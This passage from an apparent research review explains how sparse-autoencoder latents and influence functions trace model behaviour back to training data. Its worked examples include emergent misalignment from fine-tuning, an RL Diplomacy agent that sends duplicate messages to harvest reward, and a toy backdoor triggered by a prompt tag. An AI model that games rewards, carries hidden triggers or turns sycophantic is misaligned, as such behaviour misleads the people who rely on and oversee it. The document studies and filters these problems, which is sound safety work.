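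The best of the top five latents had an average similarity of 0.548 to the correct label, compared with 0.298 for a method that captions a random sample of images. The SAE method was also faster, taking 0.96 hours rather than 5.4. But it failed when the dictionary had no latent for the missing concept, so Flora and colleagues added a second method, which trains a small classifier to find the most distinctive images and captions only those. The best combination of the two methods scored 0.678.

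### What preference data rewards

Preference data consists of pairs of responses with a label showing which one a person preferred. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven such datasets with very small SAEs. They turned each response into one vector with an OpenAI embedding model, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and trained an SAE on the differences. Each latent therefore represents a way two responses differ, and there is no need to pool over tokens.

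Each dataset had its own SAE with only 32 latents, about four of them active per pair. Larger dictionaries gave more redundant and less interpretable latents and hardly improved predictions of the preferred response. A small dictionary also makes multiple testing easier to handle. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction to discard latents whose descriptions didn't match their activations, then estimated each remaining latent's link to preference:

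$$\Pr(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Including $\ell$ prevents a latent from getting credit merely because people prefer longer answers.

Predictions of preferences from the latents achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. The latents also revealed opposite preferences in two datasets. Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points in data from LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted win rate by 14 percentage points.

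Movva and colleagues then took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values for the refusal latent, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no measurable loss in other abilities. This is the strongest evidence here that screening can find examples that affect a trained model, but a keyword search for refusals might have found many of the same pairs.

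An apparent preference for or against a latent can also be misleading. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although most annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalize responses that mention it.

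### Reinforcement-learning rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the training data consists of rollouts, the model's own attempts at a task. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. They analyzed the rollouts with a Gemma 3 SAE of 262,000 latents and looked for latents that activated more often or less often as training went on.

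The researchers scored each latent in eight ways, combining four types of pooling with two measures of correlation. This produced about 2.1 million scores, of which about 105,000 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. To check the latents they selected, they asked language models which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without a hint based on the latent. The hint significantly improved accuracy for 9 of 20 single latents and 26 of 29 groups of related latents.

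People found the hints harder to use. A hint about the model playing an emperor raised volunteers' accuracy by 35 points, but one about switching languages lowered it by 28, partly because several passages contained no language switching.

Yan and colleagues used one latent to discover that the model was sending duplicate messages, each of which earned a small reward. They then noticed that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Rewarding the duplicate messages may have taught the model to repeat itself more generally. However, because the model writes its own training data, a latent that activates more often over time can be a result of earlier training as well as a cause of later behaviour.

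Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, used latents only to describe rollouts already scored with gradients. They found with a 32-latent SAE that rollouts with positive scores tended to contain explicit step-by-step arithmetic, while those with negative scores often contained shortcuts and inconsistent calculations.

### Selecting diverse training data

Latents can also help choose a small fine-tuning set that covers many concepts. Yang and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 latents on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their greedy method goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps each one that activates a latent not yet covered. If a pass ends before the set is full, the method clears the list of covered latents and starts again with the remaining examples.

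Researchers used the latents that training examples activate to choose 3,000 of the 70,000 examples in WizardLM, an instruction dataset, and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on them. The model scored 50.96 on a test of following instructions, compared with 52.04 after training on the full dataset and 46.16 after training on 3,000 examples chosen for the diversity of their topic tags.

The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, the greedy method scored 43.65, while choosing the longest instructions scored 43.29. The main comparison didn't include a randomly chosen set. Yang and colleagues also trained for 15 passes over the small sets but 3 over the full dataset, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

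*Follow the Features* (2026) and *H-MSAE* (2026) continue this work on instruction data. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to choose, order and batch examples for reinforcement learning. On a small Qwen maths model, its method reached the target accuracy in 42% fewer steps. The method also uses gradients, so this gain is not evidence for screening by activation alone.

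### Common in the data, but not taught by it

A latent can activate often on the training data because the model already had it before training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* how much the content of the data can differ from what training changes in the model. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems and fitted one SAE to activations from the original model and all its checkpoints, so each latent had the same meaning throughout.

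Training mainly strengthened latents for arithmetic symbols, LaTeX and breaks between steps. It weakened latents for the objects and units in a problem, though these would presumably be common in such data. When answers had to be in the required format, adding the strengthened directions to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after training. Accuracy changed much less when the format didn't matter.

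In a related Qwen model, Du and colleagues examined 29 problems that the trained model got right but the original model got wrong when giving its single most likely answer. The original model solved all 29 when they sampled 64 answers to each, so training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Training can also add abilities, since 2,000 further steps on the first model raised its accuracy, scored regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

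To check whether the data could have taught a behaviour, a researcher should sample many responses from the model before training, and measure the latent's activation on the same text before and after training, using the same SAE. If the behaviour was already as common before training and the activation hasn't changed, the data probably didn't teach it. If either has increased, the screened documents are candidates for a retraining test. The documents that activate the latent most strongly may still not be the ones that changed the model most, because text the model already predicts well produces only a small gradient.

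## Scoring training examples by their influence on a latent

Screening by activation doesn't show whether a document taught the model anything. Influence functions are better suited to that question. In Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues measure a training example's influence on the activation along a fixed direction, which can be the direction of a latent, instead of its influence on the loss on a test response.

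The loss depends on every token of the response, including many unrelated to the behaviour being investigated. Training examples can therefore score highly just because they share phrases with the response, as they did in Anthropic's 810-million-parameter model. Scoring examples by their influence on a direction that represents the behaviour should reduce this problem.

### Replacing the test loss

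Let $a(x)$ be the activation at some layer when the model reads the text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction at that layer. The new target is the activation along $v$:

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

The score of a training example $z$ is then

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Only the first gradient differs from the standard formula. A positive score means another copy of $z$ in the training data would increase the activation along $v$ on the test text. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but without it a positive score would mean a decrease.

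The test text is a prompt and a response. Kowal and colleagues let the fine-tuned model answer a set of evaluation prompts, had a language model rate how strongly each answer showed the trait, and averaged the gradients over the five highest-rated answers. Using only the highest-rated answer made little difference.

To target a latent, a researcher can set $v$ to its encoder row or its decoder direction. A dot product with the encoder row measures how strongly the model's activation drives the latent, while one with the decoder direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Either way, the target should be the plain dot product of $v$ and the activation. If the target were the latent's value after the ReLU or TopK step, its gradient would be zero whenever the latent was inactive, and every training example would then score zero.

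Weights in later layers can't change the activation at the chosen layer, so their part of $\nabla_\theta f_v$ is zero. EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so these weights add nothing to the score. Kowal and colleagues used layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so about half of the model contributed nothing to their scores. If training changed the behaviour mainly in the later layers, the Concept Influence scores would not reflect it.

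*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already traced concepts to training data, using the predictions of a probe inside an image network as the target. It trained 20 copies of the network and fitted a new probe to each, so the direction could differ between copies. Concept Influence needs only one model, but it assumes that $v$ keeps its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining still steered the same traits after post-training. This gives the assumption some support, though SAE latents may be less durable than those directions.

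### Cheaper approximations

Concept Influence needs a gradient for every training example and an approximate inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive simpler scores by removing parts of the formula.

Let $J_{\text{test}}$ hold the derivatives of the test activation with respect to the weights, let $J_z$ hold the same derivatives for the training example, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. For weights up to the chosen layer, the chain rule gives

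$$\nabla_\theta f_v = J_{\text{test}}^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z) = J_z^\top g_z$$

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top g_z$$

Leaving out the Hessian ignores curvature, which can change the ranking of training examples. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and the activation along $v$ rises equally with both. One training example pushes the first weight up by 2, and another pushes the second up by 1. The examples score 2 and 1 without the Hessian, but including it changes their scores to $2/4 = 0.5$ and $1/0.5 = 2$, which reverses their order.

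The matrix $M = J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top$ determines how a weight change caused by the training example carries over to the test text. Replacing it with the identity gives

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v \cdot g_z$$

Setting $M$ to the identity ignores how similar a training example's input is to the test input, as a single linear layer shows. If the layer computes $a = Wu$ from an input $u$, then $M$ is exactly $(u_{\text{test}} \cdot u_z)$ times the identity. An example whose input is perpendicular to the test input should score zero, because training on it wouldn't change the layer's output on the test text, but the approximation gives it full credit. The approximation does little harm when all the training examples resemble the test text to about the same degree.

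The test text no longer appears in the formula, but computing $g_z$ still takes a backward pass. Projection difference avoids this by comparing two activations:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}}(z) = v \cdot \bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

$x$ is the training prompt, $y$ is the training response, and $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. Training moves the model from $y'$ towards $y$, so the difference suggests which way training will push the activation. This step is a plausible heuristic rather than a derivation, because $-g_z$ and the difference may point in different directions.

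Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced projection difference in their 2025 work on persona vectors, where they used it to predict which fine-tuning data would bring out a character trait such as sycophancy. A persona vector is a direction for such a trait, computed like DiffMean from responses that show the trait and responses that don't.

The simplest score, the vector filter, drops the model's own response:

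$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{vf}}(z) = v \cdot a(x, y)$$

This method needs only one forward pass per example, but it doesn't show whether the model would already have responded the same way. For example, take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and two training examples.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the training response | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Activation on the model's own response | (2.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
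| Vector filter | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Projection of the model's own response | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Projection difference | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The vector filter ranks A first. But the model's own response to A's prompt already has a projection of 1.9, so training on A would teach it little. B would push the model much further along $v$, and projection difference ranks B first.

### What each method costs

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column extrapolates to a dataset of 100,000.

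| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Hours per 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence function | 1,161 | 32 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 33 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 3.9 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 1.6 |

The first two figures exclude the approximate inverse Hessian, which takes considerable extra time and memory for a large model. Generating the model's own responses takes most of the time needed to compute projection difference.

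The gap in compute grows with the number of latents scored. Once the activations are available, projection difference and the vector filter need only one more dot product per example for each latent. Concept Influence needs a new query gradient for each latent, which is multiplied by the inverse Hessian and then dotted with the much longer gradient of every training example.

### Removing examples and retraining

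To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in grade-school maths problems. They ranked all the examples by their influence on a persona vector for "evil", removed those at the top or the bottom, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated how evil the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100. They did the same for sycophancy.

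Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the selected examples gave an evil score roughly ten times as high as the score of about 1 from the full dataset.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The methods ranked less consistently elsewhere. Projection difference did best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical datasets, and the vector filter worked well on Llama. Both Concept Influence and projection difference outperformed standard influence functions for sycophancy in Qwen.

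The methods that need less compute worked best when the fine-tuning data resembled the evaluation prompts. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum probably produces activations unlike those of an evil response, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model more evil. A gradient can capture that effect because it reflects how training changes the weights.

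Influence scores depend on the target of the influence function as well as on the approximation. On three of the four datasets, scores from Concept Influence and standard influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant (OASST1), a dataset of over 10,000 human-written conversation trees in which about 2–3% of messages are toxic. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then ranked the data by contribution to the evil direction and trained on only the safest examples.

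The vector filter gave the best result. With the safest 5% of the data, the model still scored 67 for following instructions and only 0.8 for evil. This is encouraging because nobody had planted harmful examples for the method to find. However, the differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale, and some of the reduction may come from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data.

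### A version for preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran a larger test of a method closely related to projection difference. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. Its final training used 378,341 preference pairs, each with an accepted response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests it had refused before. These requests included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

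They scored each pair by the cosine similarity

$$\cos\bigl(v,\; a(x, y^+) - a(x, y^-)\bigr)$$

The method uses the rejected response in place of the model's own, so it doesn't need to generate any text. The direction $v$ was the average difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts that triggered the problem. Adding $v$ to the earlier model raised compliance on such prompts from 0% to 29%.

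Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-scoring pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected responses, and then repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts. Without intervention, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| How the pairs were ranked | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
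| Gradient similarity | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activation direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity, rated by a language model | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

The activation direction did best with 30,000 pairs but not with fewer. Differences of about a percentage point may not mean much, because even random removal gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%. The reported error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful responses, to 4.96%, so the activation direction accounts for only part of the fall from 7.63% to 1.66%.

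The activation direction has a clearer advantage in cost. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the activation direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were labelling errors, in which the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

### Influence and harmfulness

A language model or a classifier can often identify harmful examples directly, so it is unclear what influence scores add. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using datasets where every example was bad advice. Their target was the misaligned behaviour itself rather than a direction, and they averaged each test over 12 training runs.

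An OLMo 3 model trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% reduced it to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Bad examples therefore differ in how much broader misalignment they cause.

In a dataset that was half good advice, WildGuard, a safety classifier, separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998. The influence scores were less accurate, at 0.9171, yet filtering by influence changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. A method's accuracy at finding examples labelled harmful is therefore a poor substitute for testing it by retraining.

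Paulo and colleagues also found that EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, which leaves out the Hessian. This suggests that ignoring curvature often makes the scores only slightly less effective, at least in short fine-tuning runs. Computing the scores with a different model made a larger difference, as scores from Qwen or Llama models were usually less effective for filtering OLMo's training data than OLMo's own. This matters for latents because a researcher may want to use a different model that already has a good SAE.

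### What role the latents played

Kowal and colleagues targeted persona vectors in all of their retraining experiments. Their formula also works for SAE latents, but they didn't use retraining to test whether influence on a latent identifies the right data.

Researchers have to choose persona vectors in advance, a limitation that latents could help overcome. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two training corpora that taught a Qwen model the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector separated the corpora on all seven facts, and even that was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment. The method also can't detect a problem outside the eight traits. A dictionary with thousands of latents covers many more possibilities, but testing them all brings back the problem of false positives.

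Kowal and colleagues did use latents to group training examples. After computing each example's influence on the persona vector, they added up the scores of all the examples that activated a given latent:

$$G_i = \sum_{z\,:\; z_i(z) > 0.1} \mathcal{I}_v(z)$$

Here $z_i(z)$ is latent $i$'s activation on example $z$. The totals are meant to show what kinds of text drive the behaviour, so that a researcher doesn't have to guess from a few top examples.

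Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model but grouped its training data using latents from an SAE for a Gemma model. They call that model Gemma-3-9B Instruct, but Google released no Gemma 3 model of that size. They probably used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which has a public SAE at layer 20, the layer they mention. A latent in this analysis is therefore a label for text, and the totals don't show that Qwen has a matching feature.

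In one example, the fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with asides about identity checks and privacy law. With standard influence functions, the leading latents concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from misaligned examples. Concept Influence measures changes in activation, while standard influence functions measure changes in loss, so it means little that the top latent's total influence was nearly 2,000 times larger with Concept Influence.

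Kowal and colleagues then removed whole groups, starting with the most influential latents, and retrained. Concept Influence again changed the evil score more than standard influence functions did, especially when they removed 25–80% of the data. This is evidence that the groups are useful for filtering, but it doesn't show that each latent's total is accurate, because one example can activate many latents. An example with a score of 2 that activates 30 latents adds 2 to each of their totals, or 60 altogether. A latent can also accumulate a large total just because it is active on many examples.

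Kowal and colleagues used dictionary directions as targets only in a toy experiment. They trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text or capitals whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. They then used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but read several layers at once, and selected the directions that this training had changed most. Scoring training examples by their influence on these directions separated the backdoor examples from ordinary ones well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 at best, compared with 0.5 by chance. But the backdoor examples were easy to distinguish by eye, and they didn't test the ranking by retraining the model.

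Vetter and colleagues retrained on text chosen with SAE latents, using an approach much like the vector filter. For each of 23 latents that induced misalignment when used for steering, they ranked one million web documents by the latent's average activation. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on a latent's top 1,000 documents increased that latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases.

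The model's behaviour changed much less. For three of the latents, Vetter and colleagues turned the documents into prompts and responses while keeping the original content and tone. Training on these never produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for the same model and learning rate when the source documents were random. So training on text that strengthens a latent doesn't necessarily cause the same behaviour as steering with it. The documents may also not have been in the models' original training data, which isn't public.

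### Restricting influence to one part of the model

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also use an internal unit as the target, but they compute influence only through that unit's own weights:

$$\mathcal{I}_u(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} f(\theta)^\top H_u^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u} \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\theta_u$ contains the weights of unit $u$, $H_u$ is the Hessian for those weights alone, and $f$ measures how well the unit performs its function. Restricting the calculation to these weights makes it smaller and focuses it on the unit, but leaves out indirect effects. If a training example improves an earlier layer that supplies the unit's input, the score doesn't include that improvement, whereas Concept Influence can.

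Their main tests were on attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that move information between tokens. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head promotes "B" as the next token. For induction heads, $f$ measured how strongly the head's output promoted the correct token in random repeated sequences.

Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sample from the period in which an induction head formed, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then repeated that part of training, either ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring samples or adding extra copies of them. They changed at most about 10% of the samples.

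Removing the selected samples delayed or weakened the head's formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Random samples had little effect. The results were similar for heads that attend to the previous token. Many of the top samples for induction heads contained repetitive structures such as XML, LaTeX and lists. The method detected more than repetition, though, since adding control samples matched for repeated phrases, entropy and subject area had a smaller effect.

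These tests are stronger than checking whether the top examples look relevant, because they change the training data and measure the unit itself. But the selected samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. Models with and without the interventions eventually reached similar scores, and an induction head continued to develop even when 95% of samples in the window were ignored. A high influence score therefore doesn't mean that the unit depends on that example.

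A training example that scores highly for one unit can also affect others. Examples selected for their influence on one induction head also influenced other induction heads. In the largest Pythia model, some heads grew stronger as others weakened, so removing the examples that influence one unit may only shift its function to other units. Similar effects seem possible with latents, particularly where splitting has left several with closely related roles.

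Scoring data for one head took about 12 GPU-hours on the smallest model and 384 on OLMo 2 7B. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain the larger OLMo models.

Chen and colleagues give only qualitative evidence for SAE latents. An appendix shows the top-ranked samples for two latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M. The samples contain LaTeX math for one latent and many line breaks for the other, which matches what the latents respond to. Ranking documents by activation might well have found similar text, and they didn't retrain without the samples.

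Their suggestion to restrict the calculation to the latent's encoder and decoder weights also raises a difficulty. These weights belong to the SAE, and the language model's training loss doesn't depend on them unless the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Using the SAE's own loss instead, as in the small project on splitting, would trace the latent to the SAE's training data, not the language model's.

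## Dividing a training example's influence among latents

Concept Influence gives each training example a single score, which doesn't show what in the example was responsible for its influence. A medical question might influence a test answer because it describes the same disease, or only because it has the same multiple-choice format. Two methods from 2026 use latents to distinguish these cases. One divides an example's influence among the latents that are active on it. The other measures how the example changes a small regression that predicts the model's behaviour from its latents.

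### Crediting the latents in a training example

In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) wanted to trace medical predictions to particular words in the training data. Grosse and colleagues had already divided influence by token, using each token's loss separately. But their method scores a token only as a prediction target and omits its effect as input for predicting later tokens. If training uses only the loss on the answer to a question, the words of the question get no score.

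Yu and colleagues insert an SAE at a middle layer, so that the later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activation. Let $r$ hold the latents' values on a training example, and let $\theta_2$ be the weights after the SAE. The gradient of the training loss with respect to these weights depends on the latents:

$$G(r) = \nabla_{\theta_2}\, \ell(r, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer. The example's influence on the test loss is the usual formula, limited to the later weights:

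$$\mathcal{I} = -s \cdot G(r), \qquad s = H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$$

If one latent had been inactive, $G$ would have been different, and so would the influence. To divide the credit, Yu and colleagues use integrated gradients, raising all the latents together from zero ($\alpha = 0$) to their actual values:

$$G(r) = G(0) + \sum_j r_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j}(\alpha r)\, d\alpha$$

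This is exact, but computing the integral takes many evaluations. They therefore use only the derivative at the actual values, where $\alpha = 1$, which gives latent $j$ the score

$$\mathcal{I}_j = -\,r_j\; s \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j}$$

An inactive latent scores zero.

### One backward pass for all latents

Computed directly, $\partial G / \partial r_j$ is a vector with one entry for every later weight, and each latent needs its own pass through the model. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking the dot product with $s$ first. Since $s$ doesn't depend on the training example's latents,

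$$s \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial r_j} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial r_j}, \qquad P(r) = s \cdot G(r)$$

$P$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every latent at once. This works because differentiating the loss by the weights and then by the latents gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. The full procedure for one pair of examples is:

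1. Compute the gradient of the test loss and multiply it by the inverse Hessian to get $s$.
2. Run the training example and compute $G$, keeping the record of the calculation that later differentiation needs.
3. Take the dot product of $s$ and $G$ to get $P$.
4. Run a backward pass from $P$ to the latents.
5. Multiply each derivative by the latent's value and reverse the sign.

On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the new method took 2.2 seconds per pair, compared with about 40 for the direct method. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, it took 4.4 seconds instead of about 60. The direct method needed about 30 seconds just for an SAE's 512 latents. At that rate, 16,384 latents would take about 16 minutes, whereas the number of backward passes in the new method doesn't depend on dictionary size.

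Most of the remaining time on Llama, 1.7 seconds, goes into computing $s$. Because $s$ depends on the test example and the Hessian, a researcher could reuse it across training examples and spend only about half a second on each additional one.

That is still slow for a large training set, so Yu and colleagues first discard 90% to 99% of the examples by comparing gradients. They also estimate the Hessian from batches of only eight examples. With four or fewer, the calculation became unstable and many scores fell to almost zero. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on models that process both images and text, uses EK-FAC instead.

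### When the shortcut misleads

Using the derivative at a single point can change which latent gets credit. Suppose the part of the model after the SAE is one linear layer with weights $w = (1, 1)$, and the loss is half the squared error. The training example has latents $r = (2, 1)$, so the prediction is 3. If the target is 2, the gradient is $G(r) = (w \cdot r - 2)\,r = (2, 1)$. With $s = (1, -1)$, the example's influence on the test loss is −1, so training on it should lower that loss.

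| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative averaged from zero to the actual values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Derivative at the actual values only | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The shortcut gives all the credit to latent 1, whereas the exact method gives it all to latent 2. The shortcut's scores sum to four times the true influence, so they aren't shares of a total. These numbers are chosen to make the problem obvious, and real cases may be milder. Averaging the derivative over several points for the highest-scoring pairs would show whether the order holds.

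Under the formula, a negative score means that the training example lowers the test loss, but Yu and colleagues say that positive scores indicate helpful examples. Anyone using the method should check the sign on a case with a known answer, such as a training example identical to the test question.

### The cost of inserting the SAE

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and medicine, then trained SAEs on the fine-tuned models. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, inserting the SAE reduced Llama's accuracy from 72.8% to 70.4% and Qwen's from 77.6% to 76.8%.

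Llama would have lost only 0.2 points with a later layer, but that layer's latents had less effect on the answers. Removing the 50 highest-ranked latents changed 65% of answers at layer 10 and 46% at layer 13. Yu and colleagues therefore restricted their choice of layer to the middle half of the network.

A small drop in accuracy can hide larger changes in the model's answers, because some may become right while others become wrong. The scores describe the model with the SAE inserted, so they explain the original model's answer only if inserting the SAE leaves that answer unchanged.

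### Are the latents independent?

Yu and colleagues argue that influence is hard to interpret when the units are correlated, as words are, and that latents are close to independent. They support this by comparing correlations in the fine-tuned Llama model. Both SAEs below have 256 active latents per token. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions over which activity is spread.

| Units | Mean absolute correlation | Pairs below 0.1 | Stable rank |
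|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.121 | 64.9% | 5.4 |
| Activations before the SAE | 0.824 | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| SAE with 2,048 latents | 0.095 | 75.4% | 7.8 |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 0.008 | 98.7% | 25.0 |

The larger dictionary looks far better, but sparsity alone could produce much of this pattern. An average latent is active on 12.5% of tokens in the smaller SAE and 1.6% in the larger one. Suppose two latents are each active on a share $p$ of tokens and never on the same token, as can happen after splitting. Counting each latent only as on or off, their correlation is

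$$-\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This correlation is −0.14 in the smaller SAE and −0.016 in the larger. The two latents are strongly dependent, because they are never active together, but in the larger dictionary they look nearly uncorrelated. Rarely active latents will therefore look independent almost regardless of what they represent. Levinson measured an average of only about 0.002 in an ordinary SAE with 20,480 latents, before adding a penalty to separate them.

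The exact division of credit holds however correlated the latents are. Credit becomes ambiguous when latents are active together on one training example and jointly affect its gradient, as in the two-latent example above. Two latents can do this even if they rarely coincide elsewhere, so low correlation across a dataset matters less to the method than how latents interact on each example.

Yu and colleagues used the 2,048-latent SAE for their OpenBookQA visualisations because its output was easier to read, so the 98.7% figure doesn't apply to those examples. They accept that uncorrelated latents may still mix several concepts.

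### Removing and keeping latents

To test the scores, Yu and colleagues averaged each latent's influence over the retained training examples and ranked the latents for each test question. While the model answered, they removed either the top latents or all the others. At layer 10, removing the top 100 latents changed 96% of Llama's answers on OpenBookQA. Removing latents ranked by activation or by how often they were active had less effect, and removing random latents had even less.

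Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in image-and-text models. Removing the 256 highest-ranked latents changed 38.3% of a Gemma model's answers to questions about pictures, compared with 8.3% when they ranked latents by activation. Keeping only 64 latents preserved 75.0% of answers, compared with 48.3% under the activation ranking.

These results show that the ranking finds latents the answer depends on, but not that it finds the right training examples, because the tests change only the latents on the test question, not the training data. The ranking also had an advantage because $s$ contains the gradient of the test loss, while the other rankings used no gradients. A fairer comparison would include activation times gradient on the test question, which needs no training data. That simpler score might do equally well, given how well gradients predicted ablation effects in Guo and colleagues'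 experiments.

When Yao and colleagues recomputed the scores for the same questions with the images removed, the ranking of training examples changed much more than the ranking of latents. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the correlations between rankings with and without the image were 0.54 to 0.80 for latents and −0.80 to −0.56 for training examples.

A researcher could therefore confirm the latents by masking and still know little about which examples mattered. The negative correlations are strange, because unrelated rankings would have a correlation near zero. Yao and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a real change in which training data supports the answer, but they leave comparison with retraining to future work.

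### The Orion example

One OpenBookQA question asks why the Earth's rotation makes the constellation Orion appear to change position. The fine-tuned model answered it correctly, but the original model did not. The most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation causes stars to appear to move across the sky.

Two latents stood out on that example. Latent 1338 was mainly active on the phrase about the Earth rotating on its axis and on "across the sky". Latent 1835 was active on "Earth", "causes", "appear" and answer options such as "daytime". Yu and colleagues conclude that the model relied on a shared concept rather than matching words.

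The latents make the match easier to understand, but the two questions share a lot of vocabulary, and an ordinary text search would probably have found the same example. One of Yu and colleagues' medical cases is more persuasive. It pairs a question about which airways are affected in a wheezing child with one about a physical sign of severe asthma. The questions ask for different facts, and the latents they share concern wheezing and difficulty breathing. In both cases, they did not retrain the model without the matched example to see whether it would get the test question wrong.

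### From 12,288 latents to 75

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask more broadly how a training example changes the rule that determines whether a model refuses. Mechanistic Data Attribution needs a known unit as its target, but the unit that controls a behaviour like this may be unknown. Habibi and colleagues therefore approximate the rule with a regression on latents and use the regression's weights as the target.

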